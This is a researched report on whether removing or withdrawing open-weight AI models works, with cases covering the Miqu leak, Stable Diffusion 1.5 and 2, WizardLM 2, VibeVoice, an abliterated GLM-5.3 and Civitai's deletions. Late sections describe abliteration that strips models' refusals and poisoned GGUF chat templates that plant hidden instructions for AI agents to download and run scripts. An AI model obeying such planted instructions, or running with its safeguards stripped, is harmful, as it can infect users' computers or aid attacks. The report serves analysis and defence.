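For many open-weight models, the developer has given up the right to object to redistribution. Stable Diffusion 1.5's license, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, forbids certain harmful uses but grants perpetual, irrevocable rights to copy and redistribute the model. After Runway deleted its page for the model in 2024, people who already had a copy could still lawfully upload it elsewhere under the license's conditions, and new users could lawfully download it. A takedown notice claiming that such copies were unauthorized would be wrong.

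Apache 2.0, another common license, also grants irrevocable rights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found it on 223 of the top 500 models, and permissive licenses of some kind on 61.4 percent. About a fifth came with a policy restricting their use, such as the policies for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models.

These licenses give users permission to copy the weights, which they may not need if copyright does not cover weights. Copies of a model released on irrevocable terms are lawful whether or not copyright applies, so a developer who regrets the release has to rely on persuasion.

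## Why did Mistral leave the leaked Miqu model online?

Mistral seems never to have asked Hugging Face to remove Miqu, though Meta had done so with LLaMA and Hugging Face would probably have complied. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, responded to the leak with what looked like a joke and gave no reason for leaving the model up. Judging from what he said about the model and how fast other people copied it, the most likely explanation is that Mistral had little to lose by leaving an old model online and that a takedown would have achieved little.

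### The upload

On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on 4chan that day. The file list in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* shows three quantized versions of the model, labeled 2-bit (25.5 gigabytes), 4-bit (41.4 gigabytes) and 5-bit (48.8 gigabytes). Even the largest would fit in the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer.

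Miqu Dev didn't say who had made the model, but told users to format their prompts as they would for Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company was known for releasing models with little or no announcement. Others blamed a rogue employee or customer.

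People cared about the answer because Miqu was unusually good for a model anyone could download. In users' first tests, summarized in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, it mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model at the time. It beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, in some tests, and every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4 in one.

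These were quick tests by enthusiasts. *added NOMERGE license*, 152334H's page for a converted copy of the model, gives fuller scores. The copy averaged 76.59 on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, with 75.49 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and 67.7 percent on school mathematics problems. On the leaderboard's later, harder tests, it averaged 28.82 and solved 10.8 percent of the hardest competition mathematics problems.

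### What Mensch said

Mensch confirmed where the model came from on January 31, in a post on X that Dataconomy reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had "trained and distributed" this model "quite openly", which evidently meant giving the weights to selected customers. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee.

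Mensch said Mistral wanted to offer those customers something quickly, so it retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. It finished pretraining, the longest phase of training, on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The model was about four months old when it leaked. Mensch added that the company had "made good progress since" and told readers to "stay tuned!"

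He also commented on the Hugging Face page. VentureBeat and The Decoder reported that he suggested the poster "might consider attribution" and did not request a takedown there.

Mistral does not appear to have changed its mind. Hugging Face's *Takedown notices* lists 15 notices received between June 2022 and July 2024, including Meta's notice about LLaMA, and none came from Mistral. A private request might not appear on the list, but Miqu Dev's page was still online in April 2025, more than a year after the leak, so any such request had not worked.

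Some users asked for the model to be removed. In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one argued that leaving it up showed disrespect for Mistral's contributions and might discourage other companies from sharing their work. On February 7, in a separate discussion with the same title, BarraHome reported the converted copy as "Stolen from Mistral", then closed the report the same day. User complaints, unlike a notice from Mistral, put Hugging Face under little legal pressure.

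### Possible reasons for restraint

Mensch's words best support the idea that the model was out of date. He called it old and hinted that something better was coming, though he did not say that this was why Mistral left it online. The early test results are some evidence against this explanation. If Miqu was as good as Mistral Medium on some tests, the leak gave away something close to a product Mistral was selling. One person who trained a derivative described Miqu on Hugging Face as "allegedly an early mistral medium". But a business that built a product on a leaked file would have taken a legal risk, so Mistral's customers had a reason to keep paying.

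Records also show that Miqu was built from Llama 2, but whether this influenced Mistral's decision is guesswork. Meta's license allowed Mistral to modify Llama 2, but a takedown notice would have claimed rights in weights that started out as Meta's. It is also unclear whether anyone can hold copyright in weights at all. These problems would have made a notice awkward, but they probably weren't decisive, because hosts rarely examine such claims.

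The leak was also good publicity. Based on the leak of an old model, VentureBeat speculated that Mistral might already have one that matched or exceeded GPT-4. Mistral's reputation rested partly on open models, and a takedown could have annoyed the people who admired it for them. Mensch's "Stay tuned!" suggests that he was happy to use the attention, but there is no evidence that he left the model up to get it.

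Finally, a takedown was unlikely to work. When the user in the first *Ethical issue(s)* discussion suggested removing Miqu, one person replied that they would upload it again themselves and another said they were putting it on a torrent. In another Hugging Face discussion, a user contrasted Mensch's restraint with Meta's takedowns and argued that training a better model would cost less than suing an unlimited number of people. It is unknown whether Mensch reasoned the same way. Meta had pursued takedowns despite poor prospects, and a notice to Hugging Face takes little more effort than an email, so futility alone doesn't explain why Mistral sent none. Futility is a more convincing explanation when combined with the model's age, because even an easy request is hardly worth making if the company would gain almost nothing from its success.

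### What people built from the leak

Miqu Dev had published only quantized files, which are suitable for running a model but inconvenient for altering it, because tools for further training and merging generally expect 16-bit weights. The user 152334H therefore converted the 5-bit file to 16 bits. Featherless's catalogue entry *miqu-1-70b-sf* gives the date as January 30, the day before Mensch confirmed the leak.

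The conversion could not restore the precision that quantization had removed, so Labonne's description of the converted model as an "unquantized version" overstated its precision. 152334H gave the same prompt to the converted model and the 5-bit original, and their answers matched for the first 22 words before diverging.

Once 16-bit weights were available, people began making derivatives almost immediately. Two developers, Undi and IkariDev, made *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) in a quick training run, which Featherless dates to January 31. By April 2025, Hugging Face listed 25 further-trained models, 50 merges, 14 quantized copies and 13 adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a model) based on 152334H's version.

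The user wolfram enlarged Miqu without doing any training. Miqu is a stack of 80 layers, each of which processes the output of the one below. For miqu-1-120b, wolfram cut the stack into seven overlapping blocks of 20 layers and put them end to end, making 140 layers in which all but the first ten and last ten of Miqu's layers appear twice. The commit history of wolfram's quantized version, *miqu-1-120b-GGUF*, begins on February 4, a week after the leak. The smaller miqu-1-103b repeats only the middle 40 layers. In miquliz-120b, wolfram alternated blocks from Miqu with blocks from another model, lzlv. According to the recipe on its page, 76 of its 137 layers come from Miqu.

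The table gives the latest date on which each model's page is known to have been online. An earlier date does not mean that anyone has since removed the page.

| Model | Uploader | Contents | Online as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| miqu-1-70b | miqudev | Leaked quantized files | April 2025 |
| miqu-1-70b-sf | 152334H | 16-bit conversion | April 2025 (June 2026 on Featherless) |
| miqu-1-120b | wolfram | Miqu with 60 layers repeated | March 2025 |
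| miqu-1-103b-GGUF | wolfram | Miqu with 40 layers repeated, quantized | August 2026 |
| miquliz-120b-GGUF | wolfram | Miqu interleaved with lzlv, quantized | August 2026 |

Few people were still downloading models derived from Miqu by August 2026, when Hugging Face showed 28 downloads in the previous month for the quantized miqu-1-103b and five for miquliz-120b. Better models seem to have reduced Miqu's use more than any takedown did.

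### Whose model was it?

The people who published these derivatives disagreed about what rights they had. 152334H attached a homemade "NOMERGE License" to the converted weights. It let anyone copy, modify or sell them, but banned merging them with other weights without permission and specifically prohibited using the merging tool mergekit. Wolfram made all three of the models above with mergekit. 152334H may have given permission for some of the 50 merges on Hugging Face. But 152334H had a weaker claim to the weights than Mistral did, because 152334H had only converted somebody else's file.

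Wolfram's position changed. The Hugging Face page for *miqu-1-120b* originally carried a warning in capital letters that the model was "based on a leaked asset" and had no license. Wolfram later replaced this warning, which remained on the miquliz-120b page in 2026, with an argument that weights produced by a machine are not copyrightable, so nobody could grant or refuse permission to use them. Wolfram also argued on moral grounds that models trained on everybody's work should be available to everybody. The legal argument resembles the one in Presser's draft reply to Meta, and the scholars who doubt copyright in weights would largely agree with it, but it leaves out trade secret law.

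The person behind the "early mistral medium" derivative was more careful. They gave up all rights in their own changes and stated that the rest was the leaked model. This avoids claiming ownership of Mistral's work, but it doesn't give users Mistral's permission.

Mensch got some of the attribution he had suggested. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram credits Mistral with the "original (unreleased) model" and urges readers to use the company's "newer, better, official models" instead. A takedown notice would have removed that recommendation along with the file.

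### What a watermark can do after a leak

Mensch mentioned a watermark, which suggests one way Mistral could have traced the leak to a customer. He did not say that Mistral had done so or what kind of watermark it was.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a survey that cites the Miqu leak as a reason to protect models, distinguishes marks in the text a model generates from marks in the model itself. A developer can mark a model by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then test a suspect model just by sending it that prompt. A developer can also hide a pattern in the weights, or leave the model unmarked and compare its weights with the suspect's. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) notes that this comparison typically requires access to the suspect's weights. Anyone could download Miqu's weights, but a company that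 quietly ran a leaked model on its own servers would not hand over its copy.

A mark shared by all copies shows only whose model it is. To find out who leaked it, the developer has to mark each recipient's copy differently and record who received which. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes one technique, reordering or rescaling the model's internal values. The output doesn't change as long as later steps compensate, so each client receives a file that works identically but contains a different arrangement of numbers.

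*EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each recipient's copy its own secret prompt and response. The method is for organizations that train a model together without pooling their data. In experiments, it identified the source of a copy nearly 100 percent of the time and usually reduced performance by 1 to 2 percent. The mark also survived further training and quantization. Miqu circulated in quantized form, so a mark would have had to survive quantization to trace the leak.

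Even a perfect mark of this kind identifies only the recipient, which in Mistral's case would be a company, not the employee who uploaded the file. Everyone who downloaded Miqu got the same mark, so it can't show who uploaded a later copy or who still has one. People can sometimes remove marks, and Xu and colleagues cover methods for doing so in their survey. A mark that depends on the order of the weights looks especially fragile, since anyone who has the file could reorder them again.

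The user who compared Mensch with Meta doubted that a watermark would help in court, because many open models respond "OpenAI" when users ask who made them. This is a good reason to distrust a model's description of itself, but a specific response to a secret prompt would be much harder to explain away. A watermark could therefore help Mistral win a case against the customer or a company that sold access to Miqu, but it could not delete any copies of the model.

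In *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish blame the Miqu leak on Mistral's sharing of the full model with business partners. They argue that giving outsiders only an API would prevent such leaks but would be too restrictive for auditors, who need the weights to examine a model thoroughly. For auditors, they propose secure rooms where visitors hand over their phones, or locked-down laptops that connect to the developer's machines. These measures suit a short audit better than the work of Mistral's customers, who had the model so they could develop applications. A customer that wants to run a model on its own computers needs the file, and an employee who can read the file can usually copy it.

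## What happened after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was removed from Hugging Face?

When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, software that fetched the model from Runway's page began to fail. By September 7, someone had uploaded a copy to another Hugging Face page, and most people could fix their software by changing one address. More than a year later, the copy was still getting over two million downloads a month. Runway does not seem to have objected, and it would have had no good legal grounds for objecting because the model's license was irrevocable.

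Another company had tried to get the same page taken down two years earlier, and had quickly given up.

### Stability's takedown request

Robin Rombach of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Patrick Esser of Runway developed Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. By October 2022 the public had version 1.4 and was waiting for 1.5. Runway then published 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page, and Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down.

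Hugging Face employee julien-c announced Stability's takedown request in *Legal issue(s)*, on the model's page. Stability had called the release "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). Hugging Face had not yet received a formal legal request and did not know what the two companies had agreed. It marked the model as having disputed rights, left the files up and asked both companies to explain themselves, in public if possible.

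Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that version 1.5 continued research that Runway had helped to create and publish. He denied any breach and thanked Stability for its "compute donation", which implied that Stability had no claim to the result. Stability did not argue its case in the discussion. Its legal team contacted Hugging Face to withdraw its takedown request, and julien-c closed the thread.

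Some commenters thought Stability had never had a case. Version 1.5 started from the weights of version 1.2, and the license lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result. One commenter quoted that license and concluded that nobody could steal a model descended from Stable Diffusion, even by leaking it. That goes too far, because permission to share a modified model doesn't oblige its maker to publish it. If Runway had promised to hold version 1.5 back, Stability might have had a contract claim. But neither company produced evidence of such a promise, and a Runway researcher had helped develop the model.

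Stability had more success when somebody uploaded leaked files from SDXL, one of its later models. In *Legal issue(s)*, another Hugging Face employee, multimodalart, told the uploader that the repository would be private until the leaked model was removed, and the uploader deleted the files. The uploader claimed no right to SDXL, so Hugging Face did not have to choose between two companies with competing claims.

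It is less clear why Stability wanted version 1.5 taken down. Commenters suspected that it had been holding the model back until it could make sexual images harder to generate. Later in 2022, Stability removed such images from the training data for version 2.0 and released that model. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, explaining the change: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual). A model that has learned to draw both can combine them. His remark makes the commenters' theory plausible, but he was explaining version 2.0, not the takedown request.

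In any case, the request came too late to keep the model private. One commenter described downloading it while reading the argument.

### Child abuse images in the training data

The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained it on pictures and captions from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes huge indexes of images on the web. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which reproduces the model's documentation, warns that the data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for products without further safeguards. It recommends a separate program that compares each finished picture with a hidden list of sexual concepts. The program runs alongside the model on the user's computer, and users had learned to switch it off before version 1.5 came out.

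In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION's index contained links to sexually explicit images of children. LAION immediately took the index offline. It then spent eight months cleaning the index with the Stanford group and anti-abuse organizations in Canada and the UK, and deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The cleaned index may help with future models, but it did not change the weights of models already trained on the old one.

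Stanford also identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". This complaint is about how people used the model, and it would apply even if the training data had been clean. As Mostaque's remark implies, a model may be able to produce abuse images without being trained on any.

It is uncertain how many abuse images the model learned from. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by campaigners against such models, treats it as well known that version 1.5 trained on them. This is quite likely, because the index linked to hundreds. But the developers used only parts of LAION's collection, and a program selected some of these by scoring how attractive each picture was, so a link in the full index doesn't prove that the model trained on that image.

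Two reports from 2023 gave more direct evidence of misuse. In June, researchers at Stanford and Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, reported that abusers were retraining openly available image generators on real abuse images to depict particular victims. In October, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that collects reports of such material, published a study of one dark web forum. Its analysts examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images that users had posted in a month and judged nearly 3,000 criminal. IEEE Spectrum gives no breakdown by model, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the harm came from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

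### Runway deletes the page

The model stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for eight months after the Stanford report. In August 2024 David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still publicly available. The page disappeared days later. The next day, when LAION announced its cleaned index, Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained".

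When campaigners asked Hugging Face why it hosted the model, its spokesperson, Brigitte Tousignant, did not answer directly. She told them that the company did not tolerate child abuse material and encouraged people to use a safer version of Stable Diffusion. After the page vanished, she said that Hugging Face had not removed it and referred the campaigners to Runway, which did not reply.

The campaigners claimed the removal as a victory, saying it came "seemingly in response to our questions", and the timing supports them. Companies also had a wider reason to be nervous that week, because on Wednesday French authorities had charged Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging app Telegram, in a case partly about the alleged distribution of child abuse images.

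But some evidence supports Runway's explanation. In July 2024, several of the model's components on Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had not changed for a year or more. Runway's statement also referred to several models and to code, which would fit a general removal of old research.

The explanation doesn't account for the deletion. Weights keep working without maintenance, and a company can label a model as deprecated while leaving the files up. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, so deleting it was sure to cause trouble for many people. Runway may have been planning to retire the model anyway and moved faster after Harris wrote, but its public statements don't settle this.

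Stability, which had once called the model its property, now distanced itself from it. A spokesperson told the campaigners that the company had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. On its *Stable Safety* page, the company's claim to filter unsafe images out of training data is limited to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI". A company can own a model that it didn't release, so these statements don't strictly contradict the 2022 request, but they suggest that by 2024 Stability no longer saw much advantage in being associated with the model.

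Civitai, another model hub, kept version 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. Its spokesperson told the campaigners that Civitai knew nothing about the model's training data, although the model card named LAION, and would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thiel wanted developers and hubs to stop distributing all such "tainted models".

### What broke, and how users fixed it

Software usually identifies a model on Hugging Face by the owner's account and the model's name, in this case "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5". The first time such a program runs, it downloads the model's files and saves them in a folder called a cache, so it can load them from there on later runs. A program that had already run on a laptop could therefore keep working after August 29 if nobody had emptied the cache. The same program failed on a new laptop, or on a rented machine that starts out blank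 each time.

One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, wanted to train the model further but got only a "404" error, the web's standard code for a missing page, with no explanation. Thinking the problem was with accepting the license, the user asked Hugging Face for a reset or for access. Another person replied that Runway's repository no longer existed and suggested one "with the same content".

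Most people seem to have adopted this mirror. It belongs to a Hugging Face account named SD v1.5, which has one member and whose stated interest is "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". The account also hosts Runway's inpainting version, which fills in a chosen part of a picture. The mirror's owner kept Runway's documentation, marked the changes in color and added a notice that the page had no connection with Runway. Because the files were arranged in the same way as Runway's, programmers could usually switch to the mirror by changing only the account name in one line of code.

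Anyone can upload a file and call it Stable Diffusion 1.5, so users had some reason to be wary of a stranger's copy. Comfy-Org, the organization behind the image-generation program ComfyUI, posted an archive of the model. Its description, repeated on Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, identifies one file as "hash-identical" to Runway's upload, a claim that anyone who still had the original could check. Comfy-Org described the model as several generations out of date and said it was preserving it for purposes such as testing older models.

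The copies were then copied themselves. In August 2026 a user called flishh had a re-upload of the mirror online, with the mirror's notice about Runway still at the top. That month Hugging Face also hosted a version that the makers of a software library called lucid had converted from the mirror for use with their library.

Having a local copy of the weights was not always enough to run a model. A weights file may not include a description of the model's structure, such as how many layers it has, and some software looks that up online. In the forum thread *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a user had an intact file for an add-on to Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later model that Stability removed in 2025. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators, tried to fetch a small settings file from Stability's page and stopped when it couldn't. The suggested fix was to give the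 library a settings file that came with the add-on and block it from going online. Other users had run into the same problem with other Stable Diffusion files. The problem is inconvenient, but it doesn't control who can use the weights, since anyone with the settings can get around it.

### How many people still use it?

Jeff Allen, a data scientist at the Integrity Institute, found that people and programs had downloaded the model from Runway's page more than 6 million times in the month before its removal. Two copies of the mirror's account page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, show 3.77 million monthly downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November 2025, the latest count available.

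| Date | Page | Monthly downloads, version 1.5 | Monthly downloads, inpainting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original | Over 6 million | No figure |
| April 2025 | Mirror | 3.77 million | 3.31 million |
| November 2025 | Mirror | 2.36 million | 476,000 |

In April 2025, the mirror's traffic was at most 63 percent of what Runway's page had been getting, and in November it was at most 39 percent. The removal doesn't account for the whole difference, because the model dates from 2022 and was losing ground to newer ones, so its downloads would probably have fallen anyway. Downloads from the mirror fell by more than a third between April and November, even though the mirror stayed in place. The mirror's count also leaves out downloads from Civitai, the Comfy-Org archive and every other copy.

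The download count also doesn't show how many people use the model. Hugging Face counts requests for files, and software makes many of these automatically. A company that tests its program every night on a blank rented machine could add 30 downloads a month, while a hobbyist who saved the weights in 2023 and makes pictures with them every day adds none. This page also leaves out people who use a derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, since their downloads count towards the derivative.

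Downloads of the inpainting version, for example, fell by 86 percent in seven months, from 3.31 million to 476,000, while likes on its page rose from 56 to 83. Likes accumulate, so the rise is little evidence of current use. It's more likely that a few large automated systems stopped requesting the three-year-old model than that nearly three million people lost interest in it within the same few months.

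The figures show that the model remained easy to get and that a lot of software still depended on it, but they can't show whether fewer people were using it to make abuse images, which was the campaigners' concern.

### Stability removes Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI later withdrew its own successors to Stable Diffusion 1.5, versions 2.0 and 2.1. The *stable-diffusion-2-1* page was still up on September 24, 2025, but by November 14 users were reporting that both versions were gone. Some got a 404 error and others got a 401 error, which Hugging Face returns both for private models and for models that don't exist. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Stability AI had deleted the files or only hidden them.

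The reason for the removal is poorly documented. According to an AI-generated answer that the programmer lzwjava posted in *Stability AI Removed Stable Diffusion Repository*, Stability wanted to consolidate its range of models and prepare for EU AI Act requirements due in 2026. The answer paraphrases a statement by Stability on Hugging Face without quoting it. Both reasons are believable, but an AI-generated paraphrase is weak evidence of what the company said.

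Concern about explicit images is a less obvious motive here than it was with version 1.5, because Stability had filtered the training data. However, Stability loosened the filter partway through training. According to Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* catalog entry, Stability trained version 2.1 for 55,000 steps with a filter that excluded images rated above 0.1 for likelihood of being unsafe, then for another 155,000 steps with the threshold raised to 0.98, which excluded only images rated almost certain to be unsafe.

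Stability AI had not promised to notify users if it removed Stable Diffusion 2.0 or 2.1. Its *Core Models* (2025) lists the models covered by its commercial agreements and says the company will notify customers if it removes one, but neither version was on the list.

Some users found out that a model was gone when their work stopped. *Repository Not Found for url* describes how xzhang14, a student on a DeepLearning.AI course, tried to generate a picture of a mango with a wormhole in it for an exercise on inspecting food with AI. The notebook couldn't find its local copy of Stable Diffusion 2, and its attempt to download the model from Hugging Face failed. The course staff fixed the exercise by putting a copy of the model back in the course's own files, so it no longer depended on Stability's page.

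Others missed the model itself. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, one user asked for its return because they preferred its colors and less "polished" pictures to those of newer versions, and another offered to pay for hosting. People pointed them to mirrors. When they asked for a version that ran online, a user called John6666 built one on Hugging Face's own service for hosting small applications, so people could again generate pictures with the model on the site from which Stability had withdrawn it.

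Microsoft's catalog of AI models still listed Stable Diffusion 2.1 in March 2026. In June it also listed the 2.0 inpainting model, as *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-inpainting*, with a warning that the model did not check its output for sexual content. It is unknown whether Stability ever asked Microsoft to remove the entries.

In September 2026, a re-uploaded copy of one Stable Diffusion 2.1 model was on Hugging Face as *stable-diffusion-2-1-base*. The uploader had copied Stability's instructions along with the weights but hadn't changed the sample code, so anyone who runs it will be trying to download the model from the page that Stability took down.

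## Have faster or stricter removals done better?

Faster removals have not kept any popular model out of circulation. In April 2024 Microsoft deleted a language model within hours of publishing it, but users had already re-uploaded it. When model hubs themselves remove files, copies tend to appear on other sites, or close equivalents stay on the same one. Speed mattered more in November 2026 with five model files that carried malware, because hardly anyone who knew what was in them would want to keep or share them. Some removed models may have disappeared entirely, but almost nobody tracks those.

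### WizardLM 2

On April 15, 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM 2, which it had made by further training an open-weight model from Mistral. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. In an apology on X, which Android Authority reproduced, the team said it hadn't released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new process and had "accidentally missed" a required step, toxicity testing. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). The board tests whether a model will do harmful things, such as produce violent or disturbing content. Microsoft therefore withdrew WizardLM 2 without knowing whether it was dangerous.

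In those few hours, several people downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. A year earlier, Shawn Presser's script had downloaded the full set of LLaMA files in 98 minutes, so even a deletion within two hours might have come too late.

Businesses also moved quickly. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models for customers, had launched a hosted version of WizardLM 2 just before Microsoft withdrew the model. In *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b*, OctoAI reported its own toxicity tests and still invited people to try the model. It had thus done a version of the missing check on a model that Microsoft no longer offered. OctoAI could have switched off its hosted version for every customer at once, but Microsoft had no way to do the same for the weights it had released.

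WizardLM 2 is a useful case for judging whether speed helps, but it offers little evidence about persistence. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, and none of these accounts mentions an attempt to have the copies taken down. The company had little reason to pursue them because its only concern was a missed test. A developer that acted this fast and then sent takedown notices for months might do better, at least on the large hubs, but no developer discussed here has tried both.

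### VibeVoice

Microsoft withdrew another model, VibeVoice, the following year, this time because of how people were using it. The model turns a script into speech and can imitate a particular person's voice. Its larger version can produce 45 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. According to dated notes on the project's GitHub page (Microsoft, 2025), the company released VibeVoice on August 25, 2025, and removed the text-to-speech code on September 5 after it found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notes don't describe the misuse, but impersonation is an obvious guess.

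The withdrawal may have begun as a pause. In an earlier version of the notice, still up in December, Microsoft said it had disabled the page "until we are confident" about its use. The later wording has no such condition.

Somebody had saved the large model by then. According to the Hugging Face page *vibevoice-models*, its copy comes from a backup uploaded on September 4, a day before Microsoft removed the model. The backup may not have come first, because Microsoft may have taken the files down a day before it posted an explanation. If so, whoever made the backup had already downloaded the weights or knew someone who had.

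According to the page, Microsoft had released the model under the MIT license, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute it. Like Runway, Microsoft therefore had no obvious legal ground for a takedown.

The withdrawn model has become easier to use. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* repackages it for Transformers, Hugging Face's popular software library for running models, and its instructions refer to a future release of the library that includes VibeVoice.

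Microsoft kept more control over its next speech model, the smaller VibeVoice-Realtime, which it published in December 2025. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied the voices in an embedded format and told users who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. These restrictions make the new model harder to misuse but don't affect copies of the old one.

### A hacking model removed by its host

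A hub can remove a model that its uploader wants to keep online, so hubs can be stricter than developers who close their own pages. But hubs have to decide what to remove. Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out in *Moderating model marketplaces* that this is difficult because a model can contain objectionable material but is also an open-ended tool with many uses. Ordinary content moderation has this problem to a lesser degree.

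In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. The uploader had "abliterated" the model, or removed the part of its internal workings that makes it refuse requests. A month later, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the same account still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions to get the files, and the uploader claimed that the model refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other accounts advertised models for cyberattacks, including a GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware.

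Hugging Face did not explain why it removed one model and left the others. Its policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, so the decision is easy when an uploader advertises a model for hacking. The removed version and the one that stayed up may have differed little except in their descriptions.

A ban on all abliterated models would be simpler to enforce, but it would affect far more people. In July, the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but thought that offering ready-made versions to everyone created an obvious risk. The risk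 is more than theoretical with GLM-5.3, since Anthropic found in September that the model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts.

It is unclear whether a public copy of the version that Hugging Face removed exists. This matters less than it would for an original model, because GLM-5.3 is open-weight and anyone with the skill can modify it the same way again. The removal took away a ready-made download from people without that skill, but they could get a similar one from the same account.

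### Five files with malware

Hugging Face had a much easier decision in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) described a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site that found five with malicious files. GGUF is a file format that people often use to run models on their own computers.

Two of the models had a trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that programs for running models never read. The trojan could give an attacker remote access to a Windows computer. The attacker uploaded these files on November 22 and 24, and on November 26 changed their chat templates, the small scripts that prepare a conversation for the model to read. The new templates added an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it. The other three models had templates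 that could insert hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

All five models were still online on November 27, with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) lists 1,488 and 458 for the two models with the trojan and 482 for the other three together. The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads. The number of infected computers is unknown, because one person can download a file several times and loading the model was not enough to start the trojan.

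Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But KIberblick found that another hub still offered a file with the same content hash as one from those repositories, and its page showed 173 downloads. A hub that checked its files against a published list of malicious hashes could have caught this copy automatically, because nobody had altered it.

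Disabling the pages left downloaded files on users' computers. People who had downloaded one of the two trojan models before November 26 also had the trojan, but not the template that triggered it. Düzgün published hashes that let people identify the files even if they have been renamed, and a free tool that rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights.

This comes closer to an ordinary product recall than anything Meta did with LLaMA. The owner of an affected file can identify it, can repair it for free and has good reason to do so. But there is no public list of owners to notify. The repair also keeps the weights, which were not the problem, so success here would be weak evidence that people can be persuaded to give up a model they like.

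Removing the two files with the trojan earlier would have helped. They had 1,946 downloads in less than a week, so each day probably added hundreds. Each download that Hugging Face prevented was potentially one fewer infected computer, whereas one person with a copy of WizardLM 2 could undo Microsoft's withdrawal by uploading it again.

### Civitai's deleted models

Civitai, an image-model hub, removed far more models in 2025. In May, under pressure from payment processors, it banned models designed to imitate real people. Most were adapters for larger image generators, and many users made sexual images with them without the subjects' consent. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found 33,804 adapters flagged as depicting real people, about 15 percent of the adapters in their data from January 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual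 AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai deleted 50,000 or more models after the ban. Uploads between January and May may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

Civitai announced the ban before carrying it out, and users archived models in the meantime. In July, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them generic names, so visitors and moderators could not tell from a model's page whom it was meant to depict.

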